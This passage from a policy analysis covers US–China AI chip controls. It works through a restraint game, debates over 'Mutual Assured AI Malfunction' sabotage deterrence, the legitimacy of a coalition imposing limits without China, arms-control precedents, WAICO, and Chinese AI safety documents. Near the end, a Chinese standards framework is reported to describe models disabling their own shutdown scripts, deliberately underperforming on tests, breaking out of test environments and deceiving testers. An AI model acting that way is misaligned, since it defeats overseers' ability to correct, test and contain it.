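Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defensive measures looked different from offensive ones. Chip denial lacks this clarity, because a control that enforces a shared limit looks much like one that preserves an American lead, which is the purpose of the existing controls. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are also often functionally identical, so inspecting one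 means inspecting the other. A coalition could make its purpose clearer by stopping its own developers first and letting China verify that it has.

Officials can also overlook restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither country built.

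### A game of restraint and building

A simple game includes that missing outcome. The United States and China each decide whether to keep to an AI limit or build past it, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are China's payoffs, and the American payoffs mirror them.

| | United States restrains | United States builds |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | 4 | 1 |
| China builds | 3 | 2 |

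Jervis uses the same ranking for the Stag Hunt, a story he takes from Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who expects someone else to run after a rabbit should do the same. In the AI version, both countries most prefer mutual restraint, but either may still build because it fears the other will.

Let *p* be the probability that China assigns to American restraint. Restraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to China on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. China therefore restrains if *p* is at least 1/2.

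Denial can change this calculation in two ways. It may reduce the value of mutual restraint by an amount *d*, because a China that stops while short of chips could remain behind for as long as the limit lasts. It may also reduce the value of building by *c*, whatever the United States does, because building with fewer and worse chips costs more and achieves less. China then restrains if

1 + (3 − *d*)*p* ≥ 2 − *c* + *p*,

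which, for *d* below 2, simplifies to

*p* ≥ (1 − *c*)/(2 − *d*).

| Loss in value of mutual restraint (*d*) | Loss in value of building (*c*) | Lowest *p* at which China restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3/4 |

People who think denial provokes China and people who think it restrains China disagree about which effect is larger. In this game, denial makes China need more confidence in American restraint only if *d* is more than twice *c*. This is because China loses *c* whenever it builds but loses *d* only when both countries restrain, and at the original threshold the chance of American restraint is one half. If *d* reaches 1 + *c*, China has to be certain of American restraint before it will restrain itself, and if *d* is any larger, China builds regardless of what it expects the United States to do.

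Nobody can measure *c* and *d*, but the kind of limit affects both. A pause of a year or two would do China little harm, so *d* would be small. A halt lasting decades could fix China's share of the world's computing power at around a tenth. *c* depends on what Beijing wants. If it wants to overtake the United States, Huawei's four-year lag makes building much less attractive. If it wants a system slightly above a low ceiling, it already has enough chips and *c* is close to zero. Provocation is therefore most plausible under a low, long-lasting limit, which is also the kind that denial is least able to enforce.

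### Fear, trust and ambition

The game so far fixes China's payoff for restraining alone at 1. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited in this way drove the dilemma more than anything else. Denial could increase that fear, because with few chips China would take longer to catch up if the United States broke the limit. If the payoff fell from 1 to 0, China would need *p* to be at least 2/3, even if *c* and *d* were zero.

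Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to wait. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters believed that this would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

Denial also affects *p*, China's estimate of the probability of American restraint. Suppose controls make building less attractive, which lowers the threshold to 1/4, but also convince Beijing that Washington is racing for dominance. If *p* then drops from 1/2 to 1/5, China will build despite the lower threshold. The same controls could have the opposite effect if the United States had visibly stopped its own frontier projects.

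All this assumes that China would prefer mutual restraint to a monopoly. If building alone were worth 5 to China instead of 3, building would be worth 2 + 3*p*, always one more than restraining. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance would be useless in a single round. Denial could not make China less willing to restrain itself, because China would already be unwilling, and only a *c* of at least 1 would stop it from building. Defenders of the provocation argument therefore have to assume, though they often don't say so, that Beijing would restrain itself if it trusted Washington.

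Repeated rounds would make cooperation easier even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side could respond to a violation in the next round. An article in Lawfare objects that calling AI competition a race implies a finish line that doesn't exist. That is a good reason to expect further rounds in ordinary commercial and military AI, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence if the first country to build it could prevent the others from responding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) says that the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage would drive an all-out race. Governments can act on this belief whether or not it is true.

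### Mutual deterrence

The argument that denial could lead to war is that, if denial fails, the coalition must either tolerate a violation or threaten something worse. For this reason, the final step in MIRI's scheme is the use of force.

Some strategists think threats of this kind already restrain both powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It would have reason to do so whether or not the rival could control its AI, since the rival could turn a controlled superintelligence against it and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Its measures could range from espionage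 and covert sabotage to open attack. Expecting this, each side would hesitate to make such a bid.

The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues differs from enforcement by a chip coalition because China could make the threat too. They want chip controls mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, and expect the great powers to restrain each other through fear. This would make China's signature unnecessary, but it would also give Beijing something close to a veto over American projects. A government that wanted to stop China while continuing to build its own systems would gain little from the proposal.

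Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. Militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger one, they argue, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Yet making their own standoff stable would take considerable cooperation. They recommend that rivals:

- make clear which acts would bring which response;
- place large data centres far from cities;
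- distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services;
- allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

They also say that the standoff should not last for decades. It could lead toward a verified agreement, but it could not replace one throughout a long halt.

### Objections to MAIM

One objection to threatening sabotage is that the penalty is too small. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. If so, it might as well continue. They also warn of attacks launched too early on poor intelligence.

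Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It would make a determined rival spend resources on protection, push it toward less risky methods, and reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. These are real benefits, but they are not enough to enforce a limit that one violator can defeat, because a rival that is only slowed could still build superintelligence.

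Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI treaty draft, worries that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney instead question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford presents the claim that superintelligence brings world domination as the first step of the MAIM argument. If that claim is wrong, both governments have less reason to attack.

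Deterrence also requires each side to know what it must not do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the forbidden activity must be clear and possible to monitor, and that the state making the threat must be able and willing to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity helps. They note that no rival has knocked out the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Everyone can recognise a blackout, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one training a permitted model, so a government could attack the wrong one or fail to notice a violation.

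*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides, but finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain as a deterrent, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since a government that believed its rival was about to gain total dominance would consider drastic action whether or not anyone had published a theory of deterrence. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theoretic paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that similarly concludes that a race to superintelligence would itself raise the risk of great-power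 conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply strengthens the case for a limit that both countries observe, but not the case for one that a coalition imposes.

### Enforcement against a nuclear power

In one close precedent, which Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Because China now has a large nuclear arsenal, attacking its data centres would be far more dangerous than attacking its weapons programme would have been then.

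James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not change this. A state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones and software are. His example is North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but can deter every major power from overthrowing its government. A successful disarming strike would require a huge number of things to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse. The defender could respond to better American technology by moving, hiding or diversifying its weapons.

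If Fearon is right, no coalition could safely force China to obey a limit. But a restrained China would have less to fear from an American lead, because its nuclear weapons would still protect it, so both sides would have less reason to go to war over AI. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that the danger depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still act first.

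Export controls can lead to such a confrontation even if the coalition makes no threats. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international cooperation may be unnecessary in the short term if chip controls and very strong security preserve the American lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. This works only if China tolerates the lead. If Beijing responded to the lead by threatening war unless the United States stopped its most advanced project, Washington could continue and hope that Beijing was bluffing, or it could stop, which would probably require an agreement that let China verify the halt.

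The threat would have much less justification if the United States had already stopped racing. A coalition that denies China chips while keeping to the limit itself gives Beijing a reason to complain about unequal treatment, but not to fear imminent domination. The danger is greatest if the United States keeps racing while China is denied chips.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. A halt just short of AGI could prolong that uncertainty for decades. Inspections would reduce it, but an unwilling China would not admit inspectors. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, disagrees that speed would help. He sees racing itself as the source of danger because it encourages developers and governments to neglect safety and security.

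The risk of war from enforcement also grows the longer enforcement lasts. As an invented example, suppose a coalition and China had one serious crisis every five years, and each crisis had a 5% chance of leading to war. The chance of war would be about 1% a year, which comes to 3% over three years and 26% over thirty. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept even the 26% risk, but someone who puts that danger at a few per cent would not.

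There are less threatening ways to reduce the pressure to build. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to be better able to withstand a rival's breakthrough. In the game, resilience raises a country's payoff from restraining while the other builds. If that payoff rose from 1 to 1.5, a country would restrain if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that the other would too.

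### China's reactions so far

China's response to American restrictions partly tests the provocation argument. China has often retaliated, but its reactions have varied a good deal.

| American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| December 2024: new controls on chips and memory | The next day, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| September 2025: restrictions extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | In October, much wider controls on rare earths, later suspended |
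| By August 2026: restrictions from the American telecommunications regulator | Tighter export controls on drones and their components, and action against six American entities |
| October 2026: federal civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI | A formal protest |
| November 2026: licences for renting computing power to Chinese firms | A protest and a threat of countermeasures |

The minerals in the table are used in chipmaking, weapons and other advanced manufacturing. Rare earths give Beijing a chokepoint of its own, which it has used in disputes about more than chips. It began requiring licences for several of them in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and that summer they helped it regain access to chip-design software. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trade truce rests partly on an unwritten bargain, under which the United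 States avoids new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. American officials complain that rare-earth magnets still arrive too slowly.

Such retaliation does harm, but it differs from racing. A mineral ban puts pressure on Washington to change course, which suggests that Beijing still sees something to bargain over. China's investment in chip factories is better evidence that denial encourages China to make its own chips, although that investment began before the AI chip controls.

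Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips are harder to reconcile with an all-out race, because a government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably take every good chip it could get. But if Beijing had concluded from earlier controls that foreign supplies were unsafe, lifting those controls did not quickly restore its trust.

The clearest recent case is the rule on rented computing, which Washington announced on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures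 if the United States persisted. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a response.

The summit went ahead. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly, hour-long meeting and says that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

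Beijing also had an easy way to retaliate and did not use it. It had suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports after the two leaders met in 2025, and the ban would have resumed after 27 November if China had done nothing. On 24 November China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the previous suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months, so Beijing can soon make the threat again. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the new date to the trade truce, which runs until 10 January.

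China's protests alone are weak evidence of what it will do. It had used similar language in October about the American order on Chinese AI products, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August China went further and retaliated against the telecommunications measures, though it called its response "overall restrained". As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have taken any countermeasure aimed specifically at the November rule. But data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences, and Beijing's response could change once Chinese companies begin to lose access.

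These events count against the prediction that any new denial will make China break off talks. They cannot show whether Beijing has privately decided to build faster, since a government can welcome a foreign president while giving its laboratories more money. They are also weak evidence about *d*, the value that China would lose from mutual restraint under denial, because the United States was withholding chips while its own companies continued to build, and so was not offering mutual restraint.

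## Whether limits imposed without China would be legitimate

Beijing objects to the effects of American chip controls and also disputes Washington's right to impose them. An AI limit imposed without China would face the same objection even if it worked. Critics also argue that such a limit would gradually stop working because other countries would not help enforce a rule they considered illegitimate.

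### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them or reward keeping them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A coalition might have the right to stop dangerous AI projects even if most governments denied that it did, or it might be widely believed to have that right when it does not.

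The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a broad view on which legitimacy explains both why a body may use power and why others have some duty to obey it. A chip coalition could be permitted to use its power without others having a duty to obey it. Refusing to sell its own chips to a rival needs little justification. Telling a Malaysian data centre whom it may serve needs more, and sabotaging a cluster inside China needs far more. Even if the refusal to sell is justified, Chinese developers who manage without foreign chips do no wrong merely by ignoring the coalition's limits, though they may still do wrong by endangering everyone else.

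### A say for the people bound

The moral argument starts from the principle that people bound by a rule should have a say in it. A worldwide limit would bind 1.4 billion people in China. The five producer states in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement have about 550 million people, or 7% of humanity. They could also exempt themselves, since nobody else could cut off their chips.

Under Belfield's plan, the producers would keep training frontier systems through their American-led project. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. That is plausible because more governments would take part, but China would have no vote. He also wants the International AI Agency to share research and benefits, which would give outsiders a reason to accept the rules, although they would still have no part in writing them.

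A commentary in the South China Morning Post proposes that the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AI only when models come close to posing a global threat. Governments could then enforce the treaty by controlling computing power "on equal terms", instead of one side imposing controls. The hardware measures might be much the same either way, but under the treaty China would have agreed to them.

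The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them applies to building AI as well as to banning it. A project to create superintelligence would expose everyone to its risks, and neither American nor Chinese developers have asked the rest of the world for permission. A government that demands a say in a ban because the ban affects its people should therefore give other countries a say in its AI projects.

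Some philosophers reject the principle in this form. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, denies that being affected by decisions abroad entitles people to global democracy. He argues that countries do not yet depend on each other heavily enough for justice between their citizens to require a common legal order that greatly reduces sovereignty. He thinks international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the result of free and fair agreement. This helps the coalition, but his reasoning may not fit superintelligence well. If one country's project could kill everyone, countries would depend on each other completely in this field, and the case for a common order with shared rule-making would be much stronger.

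### Whether Beijing's consent would confer legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane deny that an institution needs every state's consent to be legitimate. They argue that many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so they lack legitimacy themselves and their consent cannot confer it. Requiring their agreement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". By this reasoning, neither Beijing's signature nor its refusal would show whether the Chinese people agreed to a limit.

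But a coalition of democracies would not speak for the Chinese people either. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution presumptively needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but that this consent is not enough, because democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners' interests. They conclude that an institution should also let outsiders obtain information about its work and challenge its aims, including its view of whom it should answer to.

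They propose three further tests. The more of these an institution passes, and the better it passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The table applies these tests, and the requirement of openness, to two ways of using chip controls.

| Test | Existing American controls | A limit that the coalition also obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Respects basic human rights | Probably passes | Probably passes if it only withholds chips, but doubtful if enforcement risks war |
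| Brings benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed | Weak as protection against dangerous AI, because American developers can keep building | Depends on whether China would have agreed to a joint limit |
| Acts in line with its declared aims | Doubtful, since Washington has approved chip sales to China in return for a share of the money | Passes if members stop their own projects and grant no commercial exceptions |
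| Lets outsiders challenge it | Weak, since Washington sets the terms | Passes if members publish their evidence and revise the ceiling when critics are right |

A limit that also binds those who enforce it does better on most of these tests. It could still have unequal effects, because a halt would preserve an American lead in chips, but China could no longer say that the rule existed only to hold it back.

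The tests may be too lenient for a coalition prepared to use force. Buchanan and Keohane designed them for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which need the consent of states for major actions and generally do not use coercive power.

### Catastrophe as a justification

The case for acting without China's consent depends on what would happen otherwise. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their tests if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Human extinction would meet the second condition. A coalition that expected a Chinese project to cause extinction would have a justification similar to the one for defending bystanders from an attack, which does not require the attacker's permission.

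The other two conditions are harder to meet. A negotiated limit is an alternative, so the coalition would have to show that it had made Beijing a serious offer and failed to reach an agreement. It would also have to remain willing to correct its mistakes, the most important of which could be misjudging the danger. Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. If only governments that gained from China's weakness judged the evidence, others would have good reason to doubt their conclusions. Letting foreign scientists, including Chinese ones, examine the evidence would reduce that doubt without giving Beijing a veto.

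### Whether acceptance affects compliance

The practical argument doesn't depend on agreement about morality. Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to last longer than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats are not always credible. If they are right, countries outside the coalition would be more willing to evade a limit they saw as a way to protect American companies, and suppliers who saw it that way would abandon it sooner.

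Existing controls give them some reason to see it that way, since Washington taxes H200 sales to China and its rule on rented computing favours American-owned data centres over local competitors. Japan and the Netherlands delayed adopting American restrictions, which is consistent with the prediction. But both have companies that lose sales under the controls, so the delays do not show how much doubts about legitimacy matter.

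Countries can also help enforce a rule they had no part in making. Singapore's police inspected the cloud company Megaspeed, and Singapore had its own interest in keeping access to American chips and preventing false customs declarations. Such incentives might be enough for a limit that lasted a short time. Over decades, the coalition would have to keep renewing them through changes of government and trade disputes.

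A halt that applied to everyone would remove much of the suspicion, since American AI companies would probably lose more than anyone else. But it could put more strain on TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers, because they now sell most of their AI-related output outside China and a worldwide halt would shrink that market too.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual precedent for a regime that began without China. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests it as a model for a joint American and Chinese restriction on open-weight models. Other countries would receive AI if they agreed not to release dangerous models, just as the treaty let countries have civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. McGuire replies that China did not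 join the treaty until 1992, and that parts of the idea could work even during fierce competition.

The treaty took effect in March 1970, so it operated for 22 years without China, which had denounced it as discriminatory. That supports the claim that an international regime can last for decades without Beijing, but does not show that such a regime can restrain Beijing. The treaty bound only the states that joined it, and China's arsenal grew during those years from perhaps a few dozen warheads to around 200. China also reportedly gave Pakistan a nuclear weapon design in the early 1980s.

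China gave up no warheads when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and China had tested its first in 1964. An AI limit on the same terms would let China keep whatever it had built by some past date. That might be acceptable if the aim were to stop more countries from acquiring frontier AI, but not if one Chinese system could endanger everyone.

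The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive some countries' refusal to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all acquired nuclear weapons, yet most other countries kept their promises. By contrast, a halt on superintelligence would fail if three capable states ignored it.

Countries may accept unequal rules if they receive something in exchange. About 190 have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. In return, the others received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although many were unhappy with the slow progress on disarmament. India never joined, and complained that the treaty divided the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots.

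The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to a chip coalition because it restricts exports to countries that never agreed to its rules. Supplier states formed it in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. India tested again in 1998, but in 2008 the group exempted it from a central restriction, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with India and lobbied for the change.

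### The Missile Technology Control Regime

China's record on missile exports shows what a country may promise without joining the group that writes the rules. The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement and not a treaty, in 1987. Its strictest guidelines cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, and around that time it sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

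In February 1992 China promised the United States in writing that it would observe the guidelines, and Washington lifted sanctions on Chinese companies. The next year the United States imposed new sanctions because it concluded that China was sending Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile. China denied breaking its promise. The M-11 had an advertised range slightly below 300 kilometres but could fly further with a lighter warhead. In October 1994 the two governments agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability, and the United States again agreed to lift sanctions.

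China published its own missile export controls in 2002, with a list of goods similar to the Missile Technology Control Regime's. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it, partly because of American concerns about continuing sales by Chinese companies, and it is still not a member.

China accepted much of a rule it did not help write, which counts against the claim that Beijing will always reject such rules. Its exports of complete missiles fell sharply, though transfers of parts and know-how continued. An AI limit would lead to disputes like the one over the M-11, for example about whether several connected training runs count as one. The missile dispute took more than a year to settle, and in that time a developer could finish a forbidden run.

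### States outside both camps

Most countries control no AI chokepoint and have no frontier developer. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) found in May that developing countries had not endorsed Beijing's vision wholesale, although many used Chinese products and attended Chinese training events. They were willing to work with China, the European Union and the United States to further their own development. Many were open to China's emphasis on state control but also valued human rights safeguards.

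Kazakhstan has worked with both sides. In June 2026 its minister signed the AI Opportunity Partnership, a statement on investment, chips and supply chains, in Washington (Raimbekova, *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation*, 2026). Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed China's agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ethiopia's government also signed, and gave digital transformation and technology cooperation as its reasons (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026). These governments mainly want access to the technology. They would probably resist a limit less if it still let them use permitted AI, and helped them do so, than if it only took chips away.

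Access may not satisfy those who also want a vote. At WAICO's launch, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His objection applies equally to a coalition of chip producers and to a limit that Washington and Beijing agreed on and imposed on everyone else. It also applies to MIRI's treaty draft, which has two founding powers. If legitimacy requires that everyone bound by a limit have a say in it, China's consent is only part of what a worldwide limit would need.

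### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement carried by Xinhua, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, notes that the original signatories included no Western or strongly Western-aligned country, and therefore none of the main chip-producing states.

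The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. No third country appears to have announced a ratification by early December, so the agreement was probably not yet in force, although WAICO had founding members.

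Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that WAICO would deal only with civilian AI. It would train officials, match suppliers with users, align technical standards and governance rules, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions involves capping AI training or inspecting data centres, and support for open source could conflict with a ban on releasing dangerous models. Magliveras thinks WAICO might still adopt binding principles, and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. Basu expects China to use the organisation to build agreement among members before negotiations at the UN.

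Beijing would have great influence as founder and host, but WAICO's voting rules give it no formal veto. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 ratified and only the quorum of 26 attended, 18 votes could pass a rule that China opposed. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official who said privately that Beijing wants to greatly expand the membership, mostly with countries from the Global South.

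WAICO cannot supply its members with the chips that a coalition withholds, but it could give them a different set of rules to follow and a reason to say that they already cooperate on AI safety. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members, and the US government names all three as likely routes for chips to reach China. A coalition trying to control rented computing would need inspectors from these countries to enforce a limit that neither their governments nor China had helped to write.

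## What the Chinese government says about limits on AI

Since 2023 Chinese officials have repeatedly called for keeping AI under human control. They have also called for building more of it and objected to foreign restrictions on China's access to chips. Their descriptions of the danger have become much more detailed, but China has not accepted a limit on how capable AI may become in any of the main documents it has issued on its own.

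### The main texts

China first set out a general position in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It also declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It named no country, but the American chip controls were then a year old. Equal rights could be compatible with a limit that applied to everyone, but would be much harder to reconcile with one that a few chip-producing states wrote and enforced.

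In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to "win superiority" in AI and to master high-end chips. In the official summary's one paragraph on risk, he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

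Three months later the Chinese government published a 13-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In its one point on AI safety, the government asks countries to test for risks, share information and prepare for emergencies. In another point, it asks them to build data centres and computing power faster, which is close to the opposite of a computing cap.

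The most detailed material on risk comes from TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second version of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document published in September 2025. TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about weapons of mass destruction and that humans might lose control of advanced systems. It recommended "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. According to China Daily, it also thought that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control.

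TC260 went further a year later in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that humans may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its development. It describes reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of test environments and hacked into real systems. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and another calls for timely action against risks to human survival. TC260 also calls for research on common norms for catastrophic AI risks. Yet it calls innovation the first priority, and it lists export controls as a security risk in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers.

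Between the two frameworks, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's usual description of American technology restrictions.

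| Text | Loss of control | Binding limit | Inspection | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Only as a call for human control | None | Wants AI that people can review and trace, but offers no access to foreign inspectors | Objects, without naming the United States |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Only as a call for controllable AI | None, though he wants new laws | Domestic monitoring | No direct objection, but a call for self-reliance in chips |
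| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Only as a call for controllable AI | None | Shared information and mutual recognition of safety assessments | Wants countries to remove "technology barriers" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Yes | None | A domestic assessment system | Objects, as a supply risk |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Only as a call for human control | None, though he wants laws and a global framework | Monitoring and early warning | Objects indirectly |
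| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Yes, in most detail | Principles set no ceiling | Principles call for monitoring and early warning | Objects, as a supply risk |

Mutual recognition means countries accept each other's test results. It could spare companies from repeating tests, but it would not reveal a model that a developer had kept secret.

The word "control" also covers several aims in these texts. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. Xi's Politburo remarks used "controllable" in a third way, for chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off. Sheehan and Singer add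 that, for the Party, AI escaping human control would also mean AI escaping the Party's control. A promise to keep AI controllable could therefore justify shutdown switches, censorship or a bigger chip industry, and does not by itself imply a limit on AI.

### Comments on superintelligence and a slowdown

Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September 2026 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). About three hours later, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced TC260's new framework, whose preface contains the warning about AI that improves itself.

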